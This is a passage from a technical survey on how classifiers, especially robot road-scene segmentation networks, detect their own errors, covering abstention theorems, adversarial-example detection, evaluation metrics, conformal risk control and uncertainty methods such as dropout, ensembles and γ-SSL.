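These impossibility theorems apply to a learner that fixes its rule before seeing anything from the target domain. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) obtained a positive result by giving the learner unlabelled target inputs and letting it abstain. Let $P$ be the distribution of training inputs and $Q$ the distribution of target inputs, which may be completely different. A fixed classifier from a family with VC dimension $d$ determines which of two labels is correct for every input. The learner receives $n$ labelled inputs from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$.

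With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rate of unnoticed errors on $Q$ is then at most $2\varepsilon^*$, and the learner rejects at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from $P$, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

For $d = 10$, a million examples of each kind and 95% probability, $\varepsilon^*$ is 3.4%. The rate of unnoticed errors therefore stays below 6.9% on any test distribution, even one chosen by an adversary. Deep networks have a much higher VC dimension, so the formula gives no useful figure for them.

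The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for another classifier in the family that agrees with the first on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. The proof relies on the true rule being in the family and agreeing with the first classifier on every training input. If many errors remained among the accepted test inputs, the true rule would disagree with the first classifier on those inputs, and the search would continue. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so it seldom rejects new inputs of the same kind.

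The learner must be able to abstain because, if all the training inputs were copies of one picture, it could only guess the label of any other picture. It also needs to see the unlabelled test inputs, because an adversary could otherwise find one input that the learner misclassifies without noticing and fill the test set with copies of it.

However, the guarantee still allows the learner to abstain often in the target domain. The rejection rate on $Q$ is at most the rate on $P$ plus the total variation distance between the distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If pictures of London and the Highlands had nothing in common, a robot trained in London could satisfy the guarantee by rejecting every Highland pixel. The theorem also assumes that the same labelling rule is correct in both places. A dirt track that counts as road in the Highlands but not in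 the training data would violate this assumption.

Abstaining with a guarantee under distribution shift takes more labelled data than ordinary classification. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some families of classifiers, the combined rate of errors and rejections falls no faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the family's VC dimension and $n$ is the number of labelled examples. Standard error bounds without shift fall roughly as $d/n$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a rate of 1% takes about 100 times as many examples with the guarantee.

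Detecting errors can also take more computation than avoiding them. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, proposed a less demanding algorithm called Slice-and-Dice. It groups inputs by the class the first classifier gave them, then trains classifiers within each group to find and reject test inputs that are clearly unlike the training inputs. They proved that abstaining with this guarantee is computationally equivalent to reliable learning, in which a classifier must almost never make one chosen kind of mistake. They also gave evidence that both are harder than ordinary classification. For example, rules of the form "A and B and not C" are easy to learn normally, but an efficient abstaining learner for them would also solve a learning problem that had long been open.

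These comparisons are with classification on familiar data. When the data can shift arbitrarily, no learner can guarantee a low error rate without abstaining, so the extra data and computation make possible a guarantee that reducing errors alone cannot provide.

### Deliberately manipulated inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting such inputs and classifying them correctly are almost equivalent tasks if computing time does not matter. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier.

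In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\varepsilon$. The distance can be any metric, such as the largest change to any pixel. If a detector fails this test on a share $\beta$ of images, one can construct a classifier that cannot reject inputs and fails on at most a share $\beta$ of images at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

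A detector that either labels or rejects each image, and is robust to changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of 4. If the detector accepts an altered image, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original image is within that range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 8 levels from the original, so the detector's label for it is correct. Conversely, a classifier robust to changes of 4 levels can be turned into a detector robust to changes of 8, which rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbour within 4 levels.

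For a deep network, the search would take far too long to run on a robot. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because the robust classifiers of the time seemed to be limited more by training data than by computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. Of 14 published detectors, 12 reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector's reported accuracy of 75% at a given distance implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had not been tested against attacks designed to evade them, and later attacks broke many of them.

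The theorem does not cover stickers and other adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a metric. It also has little bearing on the horse, since every altered image in the theorem starts as an image of a known class.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, do account for computing power, and let the attacker submit any input. They proved that every classification task that is learnable with modest resources has either a universal attack or a defence. The attack fools every defender with less than about the square root of the attacker's resources, while the defence withstands every attacker with less than about the square root of the defender's resources. The proof treats attackers and defenders as players in a zero-sum game, and turns the winning side's best mixture of strategies into a single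 attack or defence.

To withstand an attack, the defender must either classify most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flag them at a different rate from natural ones. The guaranteed margins are small. In one setting, the defender only has to keep its error rate on the attacker's inputs below 54%, or flag them at a rate that differs from the rate for natural inputs by 0.1 percentage points.

In one of their examples, detecting an error requires the ability to avoid it. Each input contains an encrypted bit, the public key used to encrypt it and an unencrypted copy. The right label is the value of the encrypted bit, which a network can normally read from the copy. An attacker replaces the copy with a random bit, so the network is wrong half the time. To detect a mismatch, the network would have to decrypt the bit, which would also give it the right label. The task is artificial, but the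 same construction can add this weakness to any classification task.

The result does not extend fully to generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. Disagreement between two classifiers shows that at least one is wrong, but two different generated answers can both be right. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task that has neither a universal attack nor a fixed defence when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. A defender can still succeed at this task by doing more computation after seeing the input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* cites a related 2025 proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than correcting the answers with extra computation. Segmentation is a classification task, but route planning is closer to a generative one because several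 routes may be acceptable.

### Which errors are easier to detect

Williams's claim is most convincing for unknown objects. A network with no class for horses cannot label a horse correctly, but it can reject the horse if the network's features place animals far from the known classes.

For known classes with an unfamiliar appearance, such as a gravel road, whether detecting an error is easier than avoiding it depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. Flagging everything unfamiliar is easier than learning to classify it, but many of the flags may be false alarms because the network may already classify much of it correctly. Flagging only the errors requires telling them apart from the network's correct answers, which takes much of the knowledge needed to classify the road.

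When a network confuses two known classes, detecting the error is easier than avoiding it if the image is ambiguous. If the image is clear and the network has learned the wrong boundary, detecting its errors takes nearly the same knowledge as correcting them. For small deliberate changes to the image, the proven advantage of detection is a factor of two in the size of the change, and this result ignores computing time.

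## From score to decision: setting the threshold and measuring detection

A confidence score ranks a network's outputs, but engineers must also set a threshold so that a robot can decide what to do with each one. The robot treats outputs that score above the threshold as certain and all others as uncertain. Engineers need labelled outputs to choose the threshold and to measure how well this method detects errors.

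### Ten pixels

Suppose a network classifies ten pixels, and a person finds that seven are right and three are wrong. The table ranks the pixels by confidence score. In each row, the last three columns give the result of setting the threshold just low enough to mark that row's pixel as certain. Coverage is the share of all pixels marked certain, and selective risk is the share of these certain pixels that are wrong.

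| Rank | Score | Output | Coverage | Unnoticed errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.92 | wrong | 50% | 10% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | 60% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.62 | wrong | 80% | 20% | 25.0% |
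| 9 | 0.55 | wrong | 90% | 30% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.41 | right | 100% | 30% | 30.0% |

At a threshold of 0.70, seven pixels count as certain. One of them, the fifth, is an unnoticed error, perhaps the flank of a horse classified as road. Of the three uncertain pixels, two are errors and one is a false alarm. A stricter threshold of 0.94 leaves no unnoticed errors, but only four pixels count as certain and there are three false alarms.

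Williams and colleagues compare such thresholds using precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval, and treat correct outputs as the items to retrieve. Precision is then the share of outputs marked certain that are correct, which equals one minus the selective risk. Recall is the share of correct outputs that are marked certain, which equals one minus the false-alarm rate. Some other papers treat errors as the items to retrieve, so their precision and recall measure different things.

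The $F_\beta$ score combines the two. If $a$ pixels are right and certain, $m$ are unnoticed errors and $b$ are false alarms, then

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,a}{(1+\beta^2)\,a + m + \beta^2 b}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, an unnoticed error adds four times as much to the denominator as a false alarm. Williams and colleagues use this version because they consider unnoticed errors worse than false alarms in robotics. A designer who considered a collision nine times as bad as a needless stop might set $\beta$ to one third.

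Misclassification-detection accuracy weights both mistakes equally. It is the share of all pixels that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

| Measure | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Recall | 0.857 | 0.571 |
| $F_{0.5}$ | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| Misclassification-detection accuracy | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Share right and certain | 60% | 40% |

$F_{0.5}$ is slightly higher with the strict threshold, while misclassification-detection accuracy is higher with the loose one. The better choice depends on what happens after an error, for instance whether a later stage of the system can correct it.

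### Measuring the whole ranking

Researchers who compare detectors often want a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold. The most common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten pixels form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong pixel, and the right pixel scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.762. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

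AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how often the network is right. The precision–recall curve does depend on accuracy, though Williams and colleagues mistakenly describe it as unaffected. If the scores are random, precision roughly equals the network's accuracy at every threshold, so the area under the curve rises with accuracy.

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk, listed in the last column of the first table, against coverage. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) of 0.124, where lower is better. AURC reflects both accuracy and ranking, but it gives great weight to errors near the top of the ranking, because selective risk there is averaged over few pixels.

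Of two other scores for the same ten pixels, the first ranks the three errors second, ninth and tenth, and the second ranks them fifth, sixth and seventh. The first has the better AUROC, 0.714 against 0.571. But its AURC is worse, 0.209 against 0.182, because the error in second place raises the selective risk to 50% at 20% coverage and keeps it high for several rows.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a measure without this fault. Their area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC) replaces selective risk with the share of all outputs that are unnoticed errors. It is therefore the average rate of unnoticed errors over all levels of coverage. With $e$ for the error rate,

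$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,e(1-e) + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$$

For the original ten pixels, this gives 0.050 + 0.045 = 0.095. A perfect ranking would remove the first term but not the second, because a robot that uses more than 70% of these pixels has to use some wrong ones. The two alternative scores have AUGRCs of 0.105 and 0.135, so AUGRC and AUROC rank them in the same order.

The formula can also be used to check the London results of Williams and colleagues. γ-SSL has an AUROC of 0.895 and an error rate of 29.7%, which give an AUGRC of 0.066. For softmax confidence on the Cityscapes-only network, which was wrong on 42.9% of pixels, the AUROC is 0.723 and the AUGRC is 0.160. The two terms of the formula contribute almost equally to the difference, so about half of γ-SSL's advantage comes from making fewer errors, as in the comparison at single thresholds.

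The choice of measure often changes which method scores best. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, the three best by AUGRC differed from the three best by AURC on five of the six. On one dataset of small photographs, the method with the better AURC had both lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking. The other method had a worse AURC because it made a few of its 446 errors with high confidence, and many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. Still, if a robot will only operate at low coverage, there is good reason to give the top of the ranking the most weight. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area under only the relevant part of the curve.

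### How single measures mislead

Williams and colleagues report several detectors that score well but would be useless on a robot. One baseline, a deterministic uncertainty method, estimates uncertainty from how far a pixel's features lie from those of the training data. In the Scottish Highlands, it reached its best misclassification-detection accuracy, 0.649, by marking every pixel uncertain. About 65% of its outputs were wrong, so rejecting all of them counted as correct about 65% of the time. An ensemble of five networks scored lower, at 0.634, although 17.5% of its pixels were both correct and marked certain. The deterministic method's failure does show up in its AUROC, which was 0.510, close to chance.

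AUROC can also mislead. Williams and colleagues trained variants of γ-SSL without one of its safeguards, and the features of nearly all pixels collapsed onto a single class, road. One collapsed network still had an AUROC of 0.851 in London, where the best baseline reached 0.755. At the threshold that maximized its misclassification-detection accuracy, only 25.3% of pixels were both correct and certain, compared with 62.5% for γ-SSL. Another collapsed network had a misclassification-detection accuracy of 0.902 in the Highlands, higher than any working model's, because it misclassified about 90% of pixels and rejected all of them as uncertain. The researchers discounted that result.

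They therefore plot $F_{0.5}$ and misclassification-detection accuracy against the share of pixels that are both right and certain. A good system is high on the plot and far to the right. A detector that rejects everything sits at the left edge, whatever its score, because it leaves no pixels certain. At the right-hand end of each curve every pixel is certain, so the share there equals the network's accuracy.

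Sometimes the system that detects errors best is not the one that is correct and certain on the most pixels. On New Forest images, γ-SSL detected errors better than Monte Carlo dropout, with an AUROC of 0.880 against 0.774 and a best $F_{0.5}$ of 0.855 against 0.825. But at the thresholds that gave those $F_{0.5}$ scores, γ-SSL was correct and certain on 40.7% of pixels, compared with 52.3% for dropout. Williams and colleagues accept that dropout, the more accurate model, may be preferable here, although it detects errors less well. A version of γ-SSL that trained on unlabelled London images before New Forest ones largely removed this trade-off, with an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.885 and 53.2% of pixels correct and certain.

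Measures can also disagree about which classifier is better when some inputs belong to unknown classes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares an image classifier trained in the ordinary way with one trained using CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other. The CutMix classifier was slightly more accurate and better at rejecting pictures of handwritten digits, which belong to none of its classes, but the ordinary classifier had a better AURC on the known classes. To rank the two, Li and colleagues gave each input one score for belonging to a known class and another for being classified correctly, and accepted the output only if both scores passed their thresholds. They counted every accepted digit as an error, and the ordinary classifier came out ahead. Their version of the F-score uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the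 test data, so adding a second score can never lower it. A robot with thresholds fixed in advance would do somewhat worse.

Calibration measures are a poor substitute for measures of error detection. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) applied three calibration methods to seven models that detect defects in computer code. The methods often improved calibration but did not consistently improve the choice of which outputs to withhold. Two of the methods, temperature scaling and fitting a logistic curve, normally leave the order of the scores unchanged.

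### The rule of three

All these measures describe the labelled outputs in a test. A robot's designers want to know the error rate on outputs nobody has labelled yet, and even a test without a single unnoticed error allows for some. If the true selective risk is $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of finding none among $n$ certain outputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest risk that the test leaves plausible:

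$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By this rule, known as the rule of three, 300 certain outputs without an error show with 95% confidence that the selective risk is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free outputs. A single error raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. The approximation is too rough for the four certain pixels at a threshold of 0.94, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53%, so the lack of errors among them is very weak evidence of a low risk.

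Pixel errors are correlated, because a network that misses a horse gets thousands of neighbouring pixels wrong at once. Successive video frames of the same horse also add little independent evidence. For the rule of three, $n$ should therefore be closer to the number of separate scenes than to the number of pixels.

The rule also requires designers to fix the threshold before the test. If they instead use the ten pixels to choose the loosest threshold that leaves no error unnoticed, part of its apparent success will be luck.

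### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a method that accounts for this search. The designer supplies a trained classifier with a confidence score, $m$ labelled outputs, a target selective risk and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails.

The algorithm sorts the $m$ outputs by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the errors among the outputs above the threshold and uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold to increase coverage. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps. The failure probability allowed for each bound is $\delta$ divided by the number of steps, which keeps the total probability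 of failure below $\delta$.

With 1,000 labelled outputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the search takes ten steps, so each bound may fail with probability 0.005. If 500 outputs lie above the threshold and none is wrong, the bound is about $5.3/500$, or 1.1%. This is nearly double the 0.6% that the rule of three would give for a threshold fixed beforehand.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods use labelled calibration data to set a threshold or a set of possible answers, without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of the data. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends them to many kinds of loss. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration example $i$ at threshold $\lambda$, let $B$ be the largest possible loss, and let $\alpha$ be the target. A higher $\lambda$ is stricter, and the loss must never rise as $\lambda$ rises. The method chooses

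$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

The expected loss on the next example is then at most $\alpha$. The proof starts with the threshold we could choose if we knew the next example's label, which is the loosest one that keeps the average loss over all $n+1$ examples at or below $\alpha$. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, the next one is no worse on average than the others, so its expected loss at this threshold is at most $\alpha$. In practice the label is unknown, so the method uses the worst possible loss, $B$, in its place. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never raises the loss.

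If the ten pixels are treated as independent examples, and the loss is 1 for an unnoticed error and 0 otherwise, the rule requires $(k+1)/11 \le \alpha$, where $k$ is the number of unnoticed errors. A target of 20% allows one unnoticed error, so the threshold is set just above 0.62 and seven pixels are marked certain. A target of 10% allows none, and only four pixels are marked certain. With ten examples, a target below 1/11, or 9.1%, can be met only by marking every pixel uncertain.

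This loss controls the rate of unnoticed errors among all outputs, but selective risk does not meet the condition, because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. In the first table, both the seventh and sixth pixels were right, so raising the threshold to drop the seventh and then the sixth increases the selective risk from 14.3% to 16.7% and then to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that for losses that can rise in this way, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. One remedy replaces each loss with the largest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with smoothing the average loss, which is less cautious but gives a guarantee only as the calibration set grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps. A loss that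 never rises makes the choice of threshold stable when one example changes, and this stability controls the risk. Other losses can therefore have a guarantee if the choice of threshold is stable for another reason.

Selection with guaranteed risk gives a bound on risk that holds for at least 95% of calibration sets when $\delta$ is 0.05. Conformal risk control instead bounds the average risk over many calibration sets and examples, so the risk may exceed the target for a particular robot, class or kind of weather.

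In segmentation, a designer can reduce the problem of dependent pixels by treating each whole image as one example. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (2024) applies conformal risk control to produce masks in which a pixel can have several possible classes. *CONSIGN* (2025) points out that methods that ignore relations between neighbouring pixels keep their guarantee but list more classes than necessary.

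All these guarantees depend on the calibration data resembling the data in use. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, for example, requires the calibration and test images to be drawn independently from the same distribution. The guarantee for a threshold calibrated on dry streets therefore does not extend to snow, when warnings are most needed.

### The Lisbon street-scene study

In *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026), Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues found that risk control can fail even without a shift. They filmed street scenes in several Lisbon districts from bicycles at different times of day and obtained 171,098 images with three classes: path, obstacle and background. Software produced the labels, and people checked a subset of them. The researchers kept each video sequence within one data split so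 that near-identical frames could not appear in both training and testing.

They fine-tuned three segmentation models, DINOv2, Mask2Former and SegFormer, to give an aleatoric and an epistemic uncertainty score for each pixel. For each predicted class and each score, they chose the loosest threshold that kept the selective risk on calibration pixels within a target of 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. They set the thresholds by predicted class because a robot does not have the true class. The system accepted a pixel only if both scores passed their thresholds.

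All three models classified between 96% and 97.3% of test pixels correctly. The table gives their selective risk for the strictest and loosest targets.

| Model | Target | Path | Obstacle | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1% | 0.5% | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| DINOv2 | 10% | 1.4% | 31.9% | 1.3% |
| Mask2Former | 1% | 1.3% | 65.0% | 1.1% |
| Mask2Former | 10% | 1.4% | 90.0% | 6.0% |
| SegFormer | 1% | 98.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
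| SegFormer | 10% | 35.4% | 0.9% | 4.1% |

Each model missed its target by a wide margin on one class, DINOv2 and Mask2Former on obstacles and SegFormer on the path. Some of the worst results came with high coverage. SegFormer accepted 99.2% of its path pixels at the 1% target, so its scores gave almost no warning of the reported errors.

These risks are hard to reconcile with the study's own precision figures. Without rejection, 15.8% of the pixels that DINOv2 classified as obstacle were wrong. A filter that keeps 75% of those pixels can raise the selective risk to at most 21%, even if it rejects only correct ones, but the reported risk is 32%. Before filtering, 92.9% of the pixels that SegFormer classified as path were correct, which does not fit a risk of 98% at almost full coverage. The two sets of figures may use different definitions or different pixels, so the exact sizes of the failures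 are uncertain.

The thresholds also had a weaker guarantee than the word "conformal" suggests. Badjie and colleagues state that their rule controls the expected error rate if calibration and test data are exchangeable. But the rule as written targets selective risk, which can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, and it does not account for the search over thresholds. Requiring a pixel to pass two separately chosen thresholds weakens the guarantee further, since the pixels that pass both can have a higher selective risk than those that pass either one.

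The researchers then evaluated the models on COCO, a general collection of photographs, with the classes person, car, bus and background. Pixel accuracy fell to between 83.5% and 87.2%. With a target of 1%, the selective risk was 1.1% to 1.5% for background, but 7% to 9% for people and 13% to 19% for cars and buses. The models reached even these levels only by rejecting at least 96% of the car and bus pixels. They met a target of 10% for background but missed it for the other three classes.

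Badjie and colleagues conclude that dataset shift weakens both the link between uncertainty and error and the control of risk. They recommend checking each class in each domain and recalibrating when conditions change. However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of shift, because the classes and thresholds for COCO differ from those for Lisbon. The experiment therefore does not measure what happens when a robot uses a fixed threshold in a new place.

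### Moving a threshold to a new place

Williams and colleagues tested how well a fixed threshold transfers between domains. For each version of γ-SSL, trained on unlabelled images from London, the New Forest or the Highlands, they used labels to find the threshold with the best $F_{0.5}$ in its training domain. They then applied that threshold in the other two domains and compared it with the best threshold there. The largest loss was 0.175%, from using the London threshold in the Highlands.

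This result suggests that the designers would not need to find a new threshold for each region, but it does not guarantee the same level of risk in each. For the London model, $F_{0.5}$ was 0.893 in London and 0.784 in the Highlands, even though the threshold was almost the best possible in both. The robot would therefore have lower precision, lower recall or both in the Highlands, and no choice of threshold could restore the London score. The London model is the fairest test of the three because the other two had trained on London images before moving to their own domain.

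A designer can choose the threshold without labels from the new domain, as γ-SSL does during training, but measuring the selective risk there still requires labels. A few labelled images are not enough even to choose a threshold reliably. When Williams and colleagues drew small validation sets at random 100 times, the resulting detection accuracy varied more with smaller sets.

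## How a network learns to flag its own errors

A threshold separates right outputs from wrong ones only if the wrong ones tend to score lower. Researchers have tried to achieve this by calculating better scores from networks trained in the ordinary way and by changing the training. γ-SSL combines a different score with training on unlabelled images from the place where the robot will work.

### The largest softmax probability

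Using the largest softmax probability as a measure of confidence requires no extra computation, because the network already computes it to choose a class, but it typically fails on unfamiliar things. *Fool Me Once* (2021), by Williams, Gadd and colleagues, shows a street scene in which an ordinary segmentation network confidently labelled a pedestrian's shirt as sky. The pedestrian was closer to the camera than any in the training images.

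One well-known refinement rescales the logits and makes a small, calculated change to the image before classifying it. Williams and colleagues tried the image change on their London test and found no benefit. The AUROC was 0.722 with the change and 0.723 without it.

### Disagreement between several predictions

Monte Carlo dropout grew out of dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that no unit depends too heavily on a few others. With Monte Carlo dropout, engineers continue to switch off units at random after training, so repeated runs on the same image give slightly different probabilities.

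The networks in a deep ensemble differ because each starts from different random parameters and is trained separately. Gillis and Trappenberg note that five networks are common, since adding more helps little.

Either method produces several probability distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for each pixel. Their average $\bar p$ determines the class. The uncertainty score is usually the predictive entropy of that average, or the mutual information:

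$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_{k} \bar p_k \log_2 \bar p_k \qquad\qquad I = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

The mutual information is the epistemic part of the predictive entropy, which comes from disagreement between the predictions.

Suppose a pixel is either road or vegetation, and three runs put the probability of road at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The entropies of the three predictions are 0.469, 0.971 and 0.881 bits, with a mean of 0.774. The mutual information is the entropy of the average minus this mean, or 0.197 bits.

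Mutual information is the usual choice for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a network can also misclassify ambiguous pixels, so mutual information is not clearly better than predictive entropy for finding errors. In London, it worked better for dropout, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.727 for predictive entropy. It worked worse for a five-network ensemble, with 0.551 against 0.630.

Both scores miss errors on which the predictions agree. If all five networks give the horse's flank a probability of 0.97 of being road, the predictive entropy is low and the mutual information is zero. Dropout is especially prone to this because the variants it produces all stay close to a single solution, whereas networks trained from different starting points tend to reach quite different ones. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore expect dropout to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. Dropout's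 scores also depend on the share of units switched off, which engineers have to choose.

Dropout can also locate errors imprecisely. In medical images, it tends to mark large regions as somewhat uncertain, according to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026). The paper recommends adding test-time augmentation, which keeps the network the same but changes the image, for example by flipping it, and checks whether the answer changes. The answers often disagree strongly along boundaries and thin structures such as blood vessels, where many errors occur, even if dropout gives only moderate uncertainty there.

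All these methods need several runs per image, and an ensemble also multiplies the training and memory required. A sub-ensemble needs less computation and memory because several decoders, which turn features into classes, share one encoder, which extracts the features. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) applies this design to large pretrained models. It also covers evidential learning, in which a single run outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of only a probability, and a pixel with little evidence for any class counts as uncertain. Segmentation accuracy fell drastically when one output layer produced both the classes and the evidence, so the evidential model uses a separate layer for each.

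### Distance in feature space

A network's last layers work on features, a list of numbers that describes each pixel and its surroundings. If a pixel's features are far from those of the training pixels, the network is probably looking at something unfamiliar. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean $\mu_k$ of the nearest class:

$$D_k(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)}$$

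Here $z$ is the feature vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training features spread in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. A pixel that differs from the mean by 4 in the first feature is at distance 4, while one that differs by 4 in the second is at distance 0.8, because differences of that size are common in that feature.

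Computing the distance takes one run of the network and a little arithmetic. But the distance can miss unfamiliar objects, because ordinary training teaches a network only to separate the classes it knows. The network can discard whatever distinguishes a horse from a road, and the horse's features may then be close to the road's. Deterministic uncertainty methods try to prevent this by constraining the network's layers so that very different inputs also have very different features.

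Neither version worked well on driving images. On the London images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.620, and a deterministic uncertainty method had 0.483, slightly worse than chance. Williams and colleagues say such methods do poorly under large shifts because they depend on features learned only from Cityscapes.

### Training with unfamiliar objects

In *Fool Me Once*, Williams and colleagues tried to improve the features by including unfamiliar objects in training. They took these from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and ignored its labels. The labelled driving images came from Cityscapes and Berkeley DeepDrive, a more varied driving dataset.

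A network could tell the two sources apart by superficial clues, such as typical colours, without learning anything about objects. To prevent this, a procedure called DomainMix pastes pieces of ImageNet photographs into driving images and vice versa. It also pastes pieces within each source, so that a pasted edge is not evidence of an unfamiliar object. Finally, it blurs the edges, matches each piece's hue and brightness to its surroundings, and varies the colours at random.

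The network then trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls some feature vectors together and pushes others apart. For a pixel $a$ from a driving image, the loss is

$$L_a = -\sum_{b} \log \frac{\exp(z_a^\top z_b/\tau)}{\sum_{c} m_c \exp(z_a^\top z_c/\tau)}$$

where $b$ runs over the other driving pixels, $c$ runs over all other pixels, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Making driving pixels more alike increases the numerator and lowers the loss. Similarity to an ImageNet pixel increases only the denominator, which raises the loss. ImageNet pixels never take the place of $a$, so the training does not try to make a teapot resemble a giraffe.

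But ImageNet also contains roads and cars, which the network should not push away, so the factor $m_c$ removes the 20% of ImageNet vectors that most resemble driving pixels. After this stage, a small additional decoder learns to label each pixel as familiar or unfamiliar.

On test images with pasted objects, the regions the method marked overlapped the true ones with a score of 0.51 out of 1, compared with 0.16 for softmax confidence. DomainMix contributed more than the contrastive loss. A simpler pasting method with an ordinary two-class loss scored 0.26. Changing only the pasting method to DomainMix raised the score to 0.41, while changing only the loss to the contrastive loss raised it to 0.30.

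Detecting errors was harder in real scenes. The researchers tested the networks on WildDash, a collection of unusual driving scenes from around the world, and measured how well each network segmented the pixels it did not reject. Many detectors that had beaten softmax on pasted objects did no better than softmax here. After rejecting 40% of pixels, the full method reached a quality that the others reached only after rejecting 70% to 80%. The comparison with softmax is somewhat unfair, however, because the test used the 1,000 images that the softmax network had segmented worst.

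### Prototypes and an absolute threshold

γ-SSL replaces the ImageNet photographs with unlabelled images from the target domain. These contain familiar objects, slightly unfamiliar ones and unknown ones in the same picture, as the robot's own camera images will. Nobody has to sort them, but nobody has marked which pixels are unfamiliar either, so the training needs another source of information about errors.

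The network converts each location in an image into a feature vector $z$ of 256 numbers, scaled to a length of one. It then computes a prototype for each class, which is the average direction of all labelled Cityscapes pixels of that class:

$$p_k = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i}{\left\lVert \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i \right\rVert}$$

The score for class $k$ is the cosine similarity $s_k = z^\top p_k$. It is 1 if the pixel's vector points in the same direction as the prototype, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The network assigns the pixel to the class with the highest similarity and counts the pixel as certain if that similarity reaches the threshold $\gamma$.

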